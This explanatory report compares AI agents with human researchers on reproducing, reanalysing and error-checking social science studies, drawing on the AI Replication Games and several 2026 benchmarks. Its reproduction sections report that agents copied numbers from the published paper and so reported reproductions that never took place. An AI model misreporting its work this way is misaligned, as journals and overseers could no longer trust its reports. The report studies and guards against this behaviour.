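# Measuring AI against human researchers on empirical research tasks over time

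## What is being compared, and why must the comparison be repeated?

Empirical research answers questions by collecting and analysing data. AI systems now do a good deal of this work, and researchers have started to compare their performance with that of people given the same tasks. These tasks range from re-running the analysis behind a published result to writing a whole paper. They come mainly from quantitative social science (economics, political science, psychology and related fields). Others come from machine-learning research, which has added significance because AI systems that do it well can help build their successors.

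The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks measure performance on one date. Whether AI is catching up with human researchers, or has already passed them, is a question about change, so both must be measured repeatedly.

### One study from start to finish

In a hypothetical study, an economist wants to know whether a city's job-training programme raised participants' wages. The economist must first decide whether to study hourly wages or yearly earnings, after one year or five, and whether to estimate the effect on those who enrolled or on everyone eligible. The economist cannot tell from the data which of these questions is worth asking.

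The economist then designs the study. The design has to estimate what participants would have earned without the training, which nobody can observe. If the city had more applicants than places and drew lots, the economist can use the earnings of the applicants who lost. If it did not, the economist has to find a comparison group elsewhere, perhaps in a national survey, and argue that it is a fair one.

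Cleaning the data means merging payroll records with the programme's files, removing duplicates and deciding what a blank in the earnings column means. A botched merge is an error, but dropping people with incomplete records is a choice that can change the answer a lot. In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2025) re-examine National Supported Work, a US programme of the 1970s that decided at random who received training. In the sample of men that the economist Robert LaLonde used in 1986, training raised yearly earnings by $886. Later researchers kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on file, which left 62 percent of the original trained group, and the estimate rose to $1,794. Neither estimate is the result of a mistake, and both come from the same randomized experiment.

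Next the economist estimates the effect. The effect estimate is the study's best single number for what the programme did. With a lottery, subtracting one average from another will do. Without one, the usual tool is a regression, which fits an equation to the data so as to compare people who are alike on the other factors in it:

earnings = a + b × training + c × age + d × schooling + e × past earnings + error

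Here "training" is 1 for participants and 0 for everyone else. The computer finds the values of a to e that minimize the sum of the squared errors, and b is the effect estimate. Suppose the estimate is $1,200 and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample of people to another, is $400. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from $416 to $1,984.

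Readers often misunderstand that interval. Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains in *Sampling errors and confidence intervals* that if one repeated the survey many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists that among the common misreadings. It also lists the mistaken belief that overlapping intervals rule out a statistically significant difference between two estimates, which matters whenever someone compares AI scores with human ones.

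A confidence interval also covers only sampling variation, not the bias from a bad comparison group. Using the job-training data, Imbens and Xu compared the trained men, who had earned about $1,500 on average in 1975, with men from two national surveys, who had earned about $13,700 and $19,100. The raw differences in later earnings were −$8,497 and −$15,204, whereas the experiment had estimated that training raised earnings by $1,794. With the second survey, methods that adjust for ten background characteristics produced estimates from $4 to $2,420.

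A careful study therefore includes robustness checks, which test whether the result holds under a reasonable change of method. The economist might change the specification (the set of choices about variables, sample and statistical model) and rerun the analysis. Another check, the placebo test, repeats the analysis on an outcome the training cannot have affected. Imbens and Xu used earnings from before the programme, where the true effect is zero, and every method that relied on the survey groups gave a large negative estimate. The trained and untrained men evidently differed in ways the adjustments did not correct for. A placebo test can reveal such differences, but no test can directly confirm that there are none.

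The last steps are interpretation and writing. The researcher has to decide whether $1,200 a year is worth what the programme cost, whether the result would hold in another city, and how firmly to state it in the abstract. Competent economists will disagree about all of these.

So one study mixes two kinds of work. A merge, a coefficient or a mismatch between the code and the text of the paper has a right answer that a grader can recompute. Choosing the question, defending a comparison group and wording the conclusion require judgement, which a grader can only compare with the judgement of other experts. LaLonde's exercise is a rare exception, because a randomized experiment provided the right answer for a task that normally has none.

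### Reproduction, reanalysis and replication

Published studies make convenient test material because they already have a result to compare with. However, the terms for checking a study's results are used inconsistently. In *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), the Center for Open Science acknowledges that some of its own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most people call replication. The center has since adopted definitions close to those in Dreber and Johannesson's *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (2023).

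Reproduction means obtaining a study's published results again from the original data. The analyst may have the original code or may have to rebuild the analysis from the paper's description, which is harder. In an open-ended reanalysis, the analyst gets the question and the data and chooses the method. Replication tests the study's claim again on new data, such as data from another city or another cohort of trainees.

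People find all of this difficult. In SCORE, a programme whose results appeared in April 2026, 865 researchers examined claims from social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. The table gives the main results from the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

| Exercise | Data | Method | What people found in SCORE |
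|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Original | Original | 74% of 143 papers reproduced approximately, 54% precisely |
| Open-ended reanalysis | Original | Analyst's choice | 34% of reanalyses of 100 papers came very close to the original effect; 74% reached the same conclusion |
| Replication | New | Usually the original | 49% of 164 papers replicated |

Reproduction is the easiest of these to score because the numbers either match or don't. Dreber and Johannesson call a yes or no perhaps the most natural measure when the original data and code are available. But a failure may result from problems in the original paper. SCORE's precise reproduction rate was 77% where the authors had shared data and code, and 11% where the team had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems the data and a description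 of the methods, but not the code, for 48 social-science papers. It traced most of the wrong numbers to incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers. A benchmark that marks every mismatch against the AI would therefore understate what the AI can do.

Reanalysis is harder to grade. Two thirds of SCORE's reanalyses landed outside the narrow band around the original effect, but that alone does not show that either the analysts or the original researchers were wrong. Replication rates also depend on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) applied thirteen criteria of success to the SCORE replications and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

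### Agents, scaffolds and human baselines

The AI being compared is usually an agent, meaning a model that plans steps, writes and runs code, and uses tools with little or no human help. Given the payroll files and the question about training, an agent would write the regression script, run it, fix any errors and return a table. A chat assistant offers advice but leaves a person to run the analysis.

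A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. Kohler and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in three scaffolds, and it did best in OpenCode, largely because it processed far more text there, at greater expense. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), even one short instruction encouraging the agent to stop and report difficulties raised average scores on two benchmarks, though it made no consistent difference on a third. A score therefore reflects the model, scaffold and budget together, so a statement like "GPT-5.4 got 80%" is incomplete.

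A human baseline is the measured performance of stated people on the same tasks under stated conditions, so "humans got 80%" is not enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires testers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. Few benchmarks come close to meeting this standard. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks that pair images with text. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit.

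Human participants are increasingly allowed to use AI. In *SciΠvot* (2026), a test of judgement about research plans, thirteen PhD students and postdocs answered 248 questions and got 73.4% right, with an AI assistant available to explain the material. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours and let them use Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. Both are sensible baselines for how people work in late 2026, but they don't measure what people can do alone, so they aren't directly comparable with older baselines set without AI.

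### Why one comparison dates quickly

The first randomized comparison in social science shows the difficulty. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven events, held between February and November 2024, at which teams tried to reproduce published results. Teams without AI succeeded 94% of the time, and teams led by ChatGPT 37%. The journal version came out on 2 June 2026, about a year and a half after the last event.

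That is a long time in this field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February, cites an estimate that the difficulty of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about sixfold between the last event and publication. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to ...", the evaluator METR (November 2026) put the doubling time on its largely software tasks even lower, at about 3.6 months. These estimates don't justify multiplying the 37% by six, because software tasks differ from social science. Still, the 37% was measured with the ChatGPT of 2024, used by people who had a year or two of experience with it at most, and Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result "only a lower bound".

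The people change too, as they learn what to delegate and what to check, and as their idea of ordinary work shifts. In October 2026 the Harvard economist Jason Furman told Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, that AI was better at replacing routine analysis than at generating new ideas. Irwin adds that what counts as routine keeps changing with each new version of the leading models. Furman also rated AI, properly used, as factually more reliable than any human. He had just built a website of economic analysis with Claude, so his impression is informed and may well be right, but a two-year-old experiment can neither support nor refute it.

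A single experiment like the one in 2024 can be excellent evidence of how the teams compared at the time, because random assignment makes the gap between them believable, but it can't show how they would compare a year later. A leaderboard without humans is easier to keep current, since anyone can add a new model the week it comes out, as one could with the 48 papers that Kohler and colleagues used. But it only ranks AI systems against each other. It can't show whether any of them is ahead of a researcher, because no researcher did the same task under the same rules.

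A sustained benchmark combines the two. Its organisers test both people and agents repeatedly over years, so that results from different dates can be compared. Suppose agents score 40%, 60% and 80% in three successive years, and people scored 70% in the first. If people are not retested, AI appears to overtake them in year three. But if people using that year's tools score 85%, AI is still behind people as they currently work. The tasks can also change. Journals have tightened their rules on sharing data and code since the papers in SCORE appeared, so a benchmark that draws on new papers each year might show rising scores partly because the papers have become easier to reproduce.

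### Who wants the answer

Journals have the most immediate use for the comparison. Some, including those of the American Economic Association, employ data editors, who check before publication that an article's data and code produce its results. Brodeur and colleagues put the cost of verifying a study at hundreds of dollars. A data editor who knew how current agents compare with trained people could give agents the checks they do reliably and leave the rest to people. In the 2024 results, human-only teams found more of the major coding errors than teams with AI help did, which suggests particular caution about using agents to find errors. An editor would need to know whether that still holds.

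Research funders face a similar choice on a larger scale. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded SCORE, which also tested whether people and machines could predict which findings would replicate. According to the Center for Open Science, people were right 76% to 78% of the time on the best measures, and none of three automated methods was consistently effective. A funder would pay for human assessors based on those results, but the programme began in 2019, and its automated methods are probably a poor guide to what an agent could do now. The funder would therefore want the test repeated before committing money for another five years.

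The third group watches for the automation of AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI systems contributing to AI research as a feedback loop that could accelerate progress, and finds little agreement among experts on how likely rapid acceleration is. This group cares most about the machine-learning comparisons, and more about the direction and speed of change than about any one score. They would treat a narrowing gap as a warning to tighten oversight before AI systems take over most of the research. An eighteen-month delay between measurement and publication, which a journal can tolerate, would make the result nearly useless to them.

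## What did the first randomized comparison, the AI Replication Games, find?

The Institute for Replication recruits researchers to re-run published social science studies, usually at one-day events called Replication Games. In 2024, researchers from the institute and several universities organised seven AI Replication Games as a randomized experiment. The resulting paper, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, reports that teams without AI reproduced published results about as often as teams with ChatGPT's help, and that both did far better than teams that had to leave the work to ChatGPT. The teams without AI also found the most serious coding errors.

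### How the events worked

The series began with a pilot in Toronto on 20 February 2024 and ended with an online event on 22 November. The 288 participants were graduate students, postdocs, professors and researchers with doctorates working outside universities. All knew Stata or R, the statistical packages used in the original studies' code. The organisers randomly formed 103 teams of about three people, then randomly assigned each team to one of three arms. The 33 human-only teams could not use any AI, the 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked, and the 35 AI-led teams had to do their work through ChatGPT.

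Each team received one of twelve papers from leading journals, on subjects such as electricity pricing, housing discrimination and whether arrests deter terrorism. The institute already knew of coding errors in these papers but had not made them public. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, the working-paper version of the study, that this was deliberate. If the errors had been public, ChatGPT might have known about them without finding them.

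At nine in the morning, the teams got the article, its appendix, and the authors' data and code. They had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks.

The first task was an easy kind of reproduction. Teams had the original code, and three of the organisers had already reproduced the results with small changes such as correcting file paths, so a perfect score was possible. That is not true of published research in general. In the institute's wider human-run exercise, *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, 2026) found that just over 85% of the claims in 110 articles were reproducible, although all the journals required authors to share data and code.

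The other two tasks needed more judgement from the graders. They counted an error as major if it could in theory affect the claims being tested, such as a mistake in coding the main outcome. A robustness check was "good" if it was clear, feasible, new and relevant to whether the paper's method was valid. Rerunning the analysis after correcting a major error also counted as good, so a team that found major errors in the second task had an advantage in the third.

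### What "AI-led" meant

The AI-led teams were not supposed to read the article, the data or the code. They uploaded everything to ChatGPT, asked it what to do and followed its instructions. The models were mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. ChatGPT could run Python, but the papers' code was in Stata or R. When ChatGPT could not do the analysis itself, teams could run code on their own computers, but only code that ChatGPT had written or supplied. They could fix only file paths and software settings without its help.

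This is very different from using an agent, which can respond to an error message and try again within seconds. In the AI-led arm, every attempt went through a person who was not allowed to look at the code. At the first two events, OpenAI also capped each user at 100 messages every three hours, and ChatGPT could not take spreadsheets larger than about 50 megabytes. The last three events came after the release of o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, but it could not read uploaded files, so it was of little use.

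Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement "proto-agentic". In focus groups held in April 2025, AI-led participants described made-up reasoning, long debugging loops and a chatbot that lost track of long material. The AI-led results reflect the 2024 models, the chat interface and the rule against looking, and their effects can't be separated. The organisers relied on participants' honesty to enforce that rule. If some teams looked anyway, they probably made the AI-led results look better than they should.

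### Reproducing the results

The table shows the main outcomes. The last two columns give regression estimates of the difference from human-only teams, with 95% confidence intervals. The regression compares teams that attended the same event and used the same software, so they nearly always had the same paper. It also adjusts for team size, seniority and whether the team took part in person.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led | AI-assisted minus human-only | AI-led minus human-only |
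|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% | −2 points (−14 to 11) | −59 points (−77 to −41) |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 | −1.02 (−1.74 to −0.30) | −1.34 (−2.02 to −0.66) |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.31 (−0.46 to 1.08) | −0.33 (−1.03 to 0.37) |
| Proposed at least one good check | 100% | 100% | 83% | −1 point (−6 to 5) | −17 points (−30 to −3) |
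| Proposed two good checks | 88% | 86% | 63% | −1 point (−22 to 19) | −25 points (−46 to −4) |
| Ran at least one good check | 94% | 94% | 57% | −3 points (−16 to 9) | −32 points (−52 to −13) |
| Ran two good checks | 79% | 80% | 46% | −1 point (−23 to 22) | −29 points (−54 to −4) |

31 of 33 human-only teams reproduced their results, as did 32 of 35 AI-assisted teams and 13 of 35 AI-led teams. Even at the lower bound of the confidence interval, AI-led teams were 41 percentage points behind human-only teams. The result for AI-assisted teams is less informative than it looks, because human-only teams already succeeded 94% of the time, which left ChatGPT little room to improve the rate.

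There is little sign that AI assistance saved time. Successful human-only teams took 82 minutes on average, AI-assisted teams 93 and AI-led teams 180. The medians in the working paper are 78, 72 and 168 minutes, so the typical AI-assisted team was about as fast as the typical human-only team, and a few very slow teams pulled the AI-assisted average up. Still, AI-assisted participants said in focus groups that ChatGPT had sped up their work.

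The AI-led arm didn't save labour either. Assuming every member worked until the team succeeded, successful AI-led teams used an average of about eight and a half hours of human time, against about three and a half for human-only teams. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that a 37% success rate could still be useful for a first automated pass, because reproducing a study costs about $365 on average at ten top economics journals. That is reasonable only for a system that doesn't need three researchers to transfer its files.

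### Finding errors

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams. This was the only main outcome on which the teams using ChatGPT did clearly worse. The evidence for it is weaker than for the reproduction result. Without the regression adjustments, a gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if ChatGPT made no difference. The number of errors found also varied widely among human-only teams, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, so a few very successful teams strongly influenced the average.

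The counts also depend on how the organisers classified errors. In the January 2025 working paper, human-only teams found an average of 1.42 minor errors and AI-assisted teams found 0.94. In the journal version, human-only teams found 1.00 and AI-assisted teams found 1.40. The teams and events are the same, so the organisers presumably reclassified or recounted some of the errors. Because the order reversed, the minor-error counts don't support any conclusion about AI. The shortfall in major errors is more believable because it appears in both versions.

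Teams also missed most of the errors that were already known, 85% on average across all arms. AI-led teams missed 15 percentage points more than human-only teams (interval 7 to 24). AI-assisted teams missed 4 points more than human-only teams, but the interval runs from 5 fewer to 14 more, so it's unclear whether ChatGPT's help did any harm on this measure. These estimates imply that human-only teams, which did best, still missed very roughly 78% of the known errors in the single day they had.

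The AI-led teams' failure is easier to explain. Many of the major errors were in code that ran without problems. In the housing paper, the code set the variable "of color" to zero both for people recorded as white and for people recorded as "other". In the terrorism paper, the authors had entered zero attacks for some countries in years before they joined the European Union, although the dataset didn't cover those countries then. You have to know what the numbers are supposed to mean to notice either mistake. The AI-led teams did not report significantly more false errors than the other teams, and many reported no errors at all.

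Over-reliance could explain why people with ChatGPT found fewer major errors than people without it. They may have followed its suggestions instead of reading the code closely. The working paper offered some support for this, because AI-assisted teams that sent fewer prompts found more errors. In the journal version, teams that sent more prompts found more errors, and the differences are not statistically significant. Over-reliance remains plausible, but these data no longer support it.

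Effort and skill may also have differed between the groups. Brodeur and colleagues note that good coders may have tried harder when everything depended on them, and that teams with ChatGPT may have shifted some responsibility to it. The AI-assisted teams averaged 8.0 years of coding experience, compared with 9.4 for the human-only teams. Random assignment can easily produce a difference of that size, but the regression's listed controls include seniority and not coding experience. In about two thirds of AI-assisted teams, the member with the least ChatGPT experience was a beginner or had never used it. Teams with more experience seemed to find errors faster, though there were too few of them to be sure.

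The result also depends heavily on which software teams used. In the working paper, the gap in major errors between human-only and AI-assisted teams appears only among Stata users, and in the journal version, human-only Stata teams did better than all other groups. Stata and R teams worked on different papers, so the cause could be the software, its users or the errors in those papers. I think the safest conclusion is that ChatGPT did not help people find serious errors in 2024 and may have hindered them.

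### Robustness checks

AI-led teams came closest to the others when they only had to propose a robustness check, not run it. Of the 35 AI-led teams, 29 proposed at least one good check, compared with every team in the other arms. The remaining six mostly proposed something too vague or an analysis that the original authors had already run. Only 57% of AI-led teams reported running a good check, compared with 94% of human-only teams and 94% of AI-assisted teams. The human-only and AI-assisted teams were nearly identical on all four measures, although the intervals for two good checks are wide enough to allow a difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction.

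### Did the gap narrow during 2024?

The experiment ran for nine months, during which OpenAI released GPT-4o and participants presumably got better at using ChatGPT, so the organisers compared the arms event by event. At most events, the gap in reproduction rates between human-only and AI-led teams was more than 50 percentage points. The gap did not visibly narrow over the first five events and was slightly smaller at the last one.

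That small narrowing can't establish a trend. A typical event had about fifteen teams, or five in each arm, so one AI-led team could change its arm's success rate by 20 points. If the true rates had been 94% and 37% throughout, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between those two arms at one event would have been roughly plus or minus 47 points. Detecting a modest change would take many more teams at each date.

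The events also differed in ways unrelated to AI progress. The organisers added screenshots of the target tables after the pilot, and the last event was entirely online. They reused a few papers from one event to the next, but no paper from the first event appeared at the last. If the November papers suited ChatGPT better, the gap would have shrunk without any change in the model.

Brodeur and colleagues reported "weak evidence" in their working paper that AI-led teams were getting better at detecting errors relative to human-only teams, but they reported no such improvement in the journal version.

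### How far the results apply

The study tested one company's chatbot on twelve papers, which the organisers could not choose at random. Each paper needed public data, code in the right language and known but unpublished errors. Very clean papers would have left no errors to find, and the organisers could not have assessed extremely disorganised ones. The AI-led success rate therefore applies only to papers that experienced people had already reproduced.

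The human scores also depend on how hard the volunteers tried. Nobody was paid, and every participant became a co-author whatever their team achieved, so AI-led teams had little reason to cheat, but all teams had little reason to stay until the end of the day. Lehmann (2026), in *Replication Games*, describes a similar problem at one of the institute's ordinary events. Of Lehmann's four teammates, one was very well prepared, one was completely unprepared, one had joined at short notice and one didn't turn up. Derek Mikola, an organiser of the AI games, replied that group dynamics were a challenge. Paid professionals with a week to spend might find far more errors than the human-only teams did.

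### The call for sustained benchmarking

Brodeur and colleagues write that, because the models were changing so quickly, "sustained benchmarking against humans will be crucial" for AI-led work to catch up with people and perhaps overtake them. A benchmark can only show whether that has happened. Brodeur and colleagues don't say how often to repeat the test, on which papers or with which people.

Two of the organisers, Brodeur and Barbarioli, have since made more detailed proposals, mostly for automating the work. *The Replication Engine* (2025) proposes a three-year, $10 million pilot in which AI agents would check papers when they are submitted, starting with 2,500 in the first year. The agents would rerun the code, look for errors, test robustness and give each paper a green, amber or red badge. *The Shifting Production Function* calls for open benchmarks of social science papers with verified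 reproductions and known failures, and for a trial at two or three journals that would measure accuracy, false alarms and cost per paper. Both proposals would produce useful data on agents, but neither describes a human comparison group.

The institute has continued to hold its ordinary games. In *1st Münster Replication Games*, Bernd invited researchers to one in November 2025, and in April 2026 Mikola wrote that the institute was preparing its next round, without mentioning AI arms. No second randomized comparison seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Kohler and colleagues, and Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, have tested much newer coding agents on social science papers, and the agents did far better than the AI-led teams had.

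Much of what a second round would need is public, including the training materials and, in I4Replication's *Reproducibility, Coding‑Error Detection & Robustness*, the data and analysis code. The error-finding task, at least, would need new papers. The working paper names all twelve and describes several of the errors, so an agent with web access could now look those errors up.

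## Can current agents reproduce published results and find the errors in them?

Given a study's data and working code, AI agents can now reproduce most published social science results without human help. Without the code, they usually get the direction of an effect right but often miss the exact number. They have also become much better at finding errors, at least in papers that contain only one. Researchers have rarely tested people on the same tasks, so few of these results show whether agents do better than human researchers.

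### With the data and the code

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduced SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The agent gets a folder with a paper's data and code, but not the paper itself. It has to run the code and answer questions about the output, such as how large a coefficient is to three decimal places or which measure has the largest effect in a figure. It can install software but can't search the web.

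Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the questions correctly, averaged over three runs. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, using GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1% correctly. If a paper counts as reproduced only when every answer about it is right, the rates fall to 78.0% and 35.8%. Claude Code's 78.0% is about twice the 37% that AI-led teams achieved in 2024, although the papers and the scoring differ.

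To separate the agents' failures from problems in the original files, Alizadeh and colleagues first ran every paper's code three times and kept only the results that matched the published ones each time. They dropped one question because their three runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. Some of the remaining code still had problems, such as missing software packages or file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. Claude Code fixed all of these. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the questions, even with extra instructions on making repairs, and scored only 47.2% without those instructions. Trouble with old code explains part of the gap between the agents, but Codex was also right on only 75.5% of the questions it answered.

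These scores are higher than they would be for papers in general because of how the papers were selected. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) reports an 87% success rate for an AI-assisted workflow on 92 studies that use instrumental variables, a method for estimating effects without an experiment. Incomplete files caused the failures.

Until recently, agents were much worse at this kind of task. CORE-Bench, from 2024, has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The best agent at first solved about a fifth of the tasks at the hardest level, and an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 later reached 51%. In REPRO-Bench, from 2025, agents rate the reproducibility of 112 social science papers from 1 to 4. The best agent chose the right rating 36.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People supplied the correct answers for both benchmarks but did not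 take the tests themselves.

An agent could also score well by remembering the paper. To guard against this, research assistants removed titles, authors' names and other clues from the SocSci-Repro-Bench files, and Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to identify each paper. Claude Code got all four of title, authors, journal and year right for 11.1% of papers, and Codex for none. Claude Code also did slightly better on papers published after its training data ended (96.2%) than on earlier ones (93.3%). Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the score.

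Agents can still score higher when they know which paper they are reproducing. Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench when they could see titles and authors. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed the titles and authors, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. Codex also failed to answer 16.7% of the questions, though it had answered all of them before. It may have used published answers earlier when the code wouldn't run, but editing the files could also have broken some of the code.

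Ten of the SocSci-Repro-Bench questions cannot be answered because the original researchers did not share the necessary data, so the correct response is "No Data". Claude Code and Codex both got all ten right in every run. But when Alizadeh and colleagues added the published paper to the folder, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3% (19 of 30 answers over three runs) and Codex's fell to 90%. The agents tended to copy the missing number from the paper. A journal would naturally give its agent the paper, so the agent could report a successful reproduction that never took place.

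SocSci-Repro-Bench has no human baseline. Its builders kept only results they had reproduced themselves, with as much time as they needed, so the human score is 100% by construction. That score doesn't show how well a researcher would do in a day, or whether a tired one would also copy a number from the paper. Claude Code's 78% can't be fairly compared with the 94% success rate of human-only teams in the AI Replication Games either, because those teams reproduced a few chosen results from different papers and had access to the article.

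### One study, reproduced by people and by agents

The closest thing to a matched comparison uses one paper, Brady and Finnigan (2014), on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. *The reliability of replications* describes how 85 teams of researchers tried to reproduce it, some with the original code and others with only a description of the methods and results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) later asked Claude Code and Codex, running Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to reproduce 72 coefficients from the same paper, and varied how much information the agents received.

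| Materials | Measure | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Same sign and significance | 95.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Original code | Exact number | 76.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Methods and results, no code | Same sign and significance | 89.3% | Over 91% | Over 91% |
| Methods and results, no code | Exact number | 48.1% | 17.2% | 58.1% |

When given the code, the agents did better than people. Their only miss was a misprint in the original paper. Human teams make mistakes even when they have the code, and an agent that can reliably run a script avoids most of them.

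Without code, the human and agent results are closer, but people only had to match the second decimal place while agents had to match the third, so the human figure of 48.1% is somewhat generous. On the strictest measure, which also required the significance stars and test statistic to match, two of Codex's five runs reproduced nearly everything and the other three almost nothing, perhaps because only some runs happened to use the original software's estimation routine and rounding. When the agents had the methods but no results, they got the sign and significance right for only 68.6% (Claude Code) and 77.8% (Codex) of the coefficients.

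Many of the agents' errors came from four choices about the data that the paper and its supplement never mention. One was how to handle the income value 999,996, which meant the person had not answered. Someone without the code would have to guess too. On this one paper, agents beat people at running code and were roughly level with them at rewriting it.

### With a description of the methods but no code

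Kohler and colleagues tested the no-code task on 48 papers, all of which people had already reproduced with the code. In early trials, agents that could see the published results often copied them, so the final design hides the paper from the agent. A language model reads the paper, describes the methods without giving any results, and copies the tables with the numbers blanked out. The agent gets this description, the blank tables and the raw data, and writes new code to fill in the tables. Automated checks then look for forbidden files or web pages that the agent opened, and for numbers that it typed in rather than computed.

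A program then compares each new number with the original in the same cell. A number within 2% of the original gets an A and one within 20% gets a B. A number with the wrong sign gets an E, however small the difference. The scoring therefore doesn't need an LLM judge.

The best agent, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold, got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, and the worst agent for 78%. Always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%. The best agent also left about a fifth of the coefficients blank, so it got the right sign for roughly 74% of the total. More than 80% of the coefficients it produced fell within the original 95% confidence interval. That is a loose standard, because the agent used the same data as the original study, so sampling error can't explain any difference. Even for the best agents, the average deviation from the original was within 2% in only a little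 over a fifth of the tables.

To find out why the numbers differed, Kohler and colleagues had another AI agent compare the new code with the original code. A language model then judged whether the difference came from the paper, the extracted description, the agent or missing data. In one case, the paper did not say which codes in the data stood for support for the Democrats. Claude Code wrongly assumed A1 and A2, while GPT-5.4 correctly assumed A4 and A5. The number of errors attributed to papers therefore depends partly on how well the agent guesses, so a better agent can reduce it even if the papers don't improve.

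Small differences between agents don't mean much here either. Kohler and colleagues ran 20 of the papers three times, and about half the coefficients changed by a statistically significant amount between runs, although the average grades for whole tables were mostly stable.

Nobody gave human researchers the same descriptions and blank tables, so it's unclear whether a competent economist would score above or below 74%. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and text of 180 studies from SCORE, 82 of which can be compared with earlier human reanalyses. The AI's estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in 40% of the studies, against 28% for people. Within 0.20 standard deviations, the rates were 65% for the AI and 66% for people.

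Holtdirk and colleagues warn against treating this as a contest. They told the AI to test the claim using the paper but let people choose any method they thought defensible, so a result further from the original isn't necessarily worse.

Another result from Holtdirk and colleagues is hard to reconcile with Kohler and colleagues' view that vague methods descriptions are the main obstacle. Across the full sample, the AI came within 0.05 standard deviations for 24% of studies whether or not it could see the methods section, and for 22% when it saw only the abstract. Removing the methods section made so little difference that improving it may not help much. However, Holtdirk and colleagues asked for one effect per study, while Kohler and colleagues asked for hundreds of table entries, where small undocumented choices probably matter more.

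### With new data to find

Replication is even harder because it requires finding or collecting new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 39 SCORE replications, of which 20 succeeded and 19 did not. The failures matter because an agent that always reports success would do very well on a benchmark of only successful replications.

The test follows the stages of a human replication. The agent first extracts the claim and its details from the paper and searches the web for suitable new data. It then preregisters its analysis, writing down the plan before running it, and carries it out. Finally, it decides whether the replication succeeded, which requires a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

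The agents did worst at finding data. Of the 19 studies with suitable data online, GPT-5 found at least one of the human replicators' sources for 12 and all of them for only three. An agent could lose points here for finding a different but suitable dataset. The benchmark supplies the data for the later stages, so they don't depend on this search. With that data and the human replicators' code, GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team for 30 of the 39 claims. It did worse when it had to write its own code. These models are fairly old by the end of 2026, and newer ones may well be better at searching.

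People did only one part of the same test, extracting information from the papers. Three trained annotators scored 71 out of 100 on it, and GPT-5 scored 64. Each annotator's score measures agreement with the other two, as judged by another language model. The final verdict is graded against the human team's conclusion, so an agent can't score better than the team, even if the team made a mistake.

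### Finding errors

In 2025, AI was poor at finding errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers from ten scientific fields with 91 errors that the original authors had admitted. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among them. Most of the errors were faulty equations and proofs or duplicated images, and only four concerned statistical reporting, so SPOT is weak evidence of how well AI finds errors in social science papers.

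SPOT has no human baseline for finding the errors. Someone had found each error on its list, but the paper's own authors had missed it. A single reviewer with a few hours per paper would probably have found far fewer than the 91 on the list.

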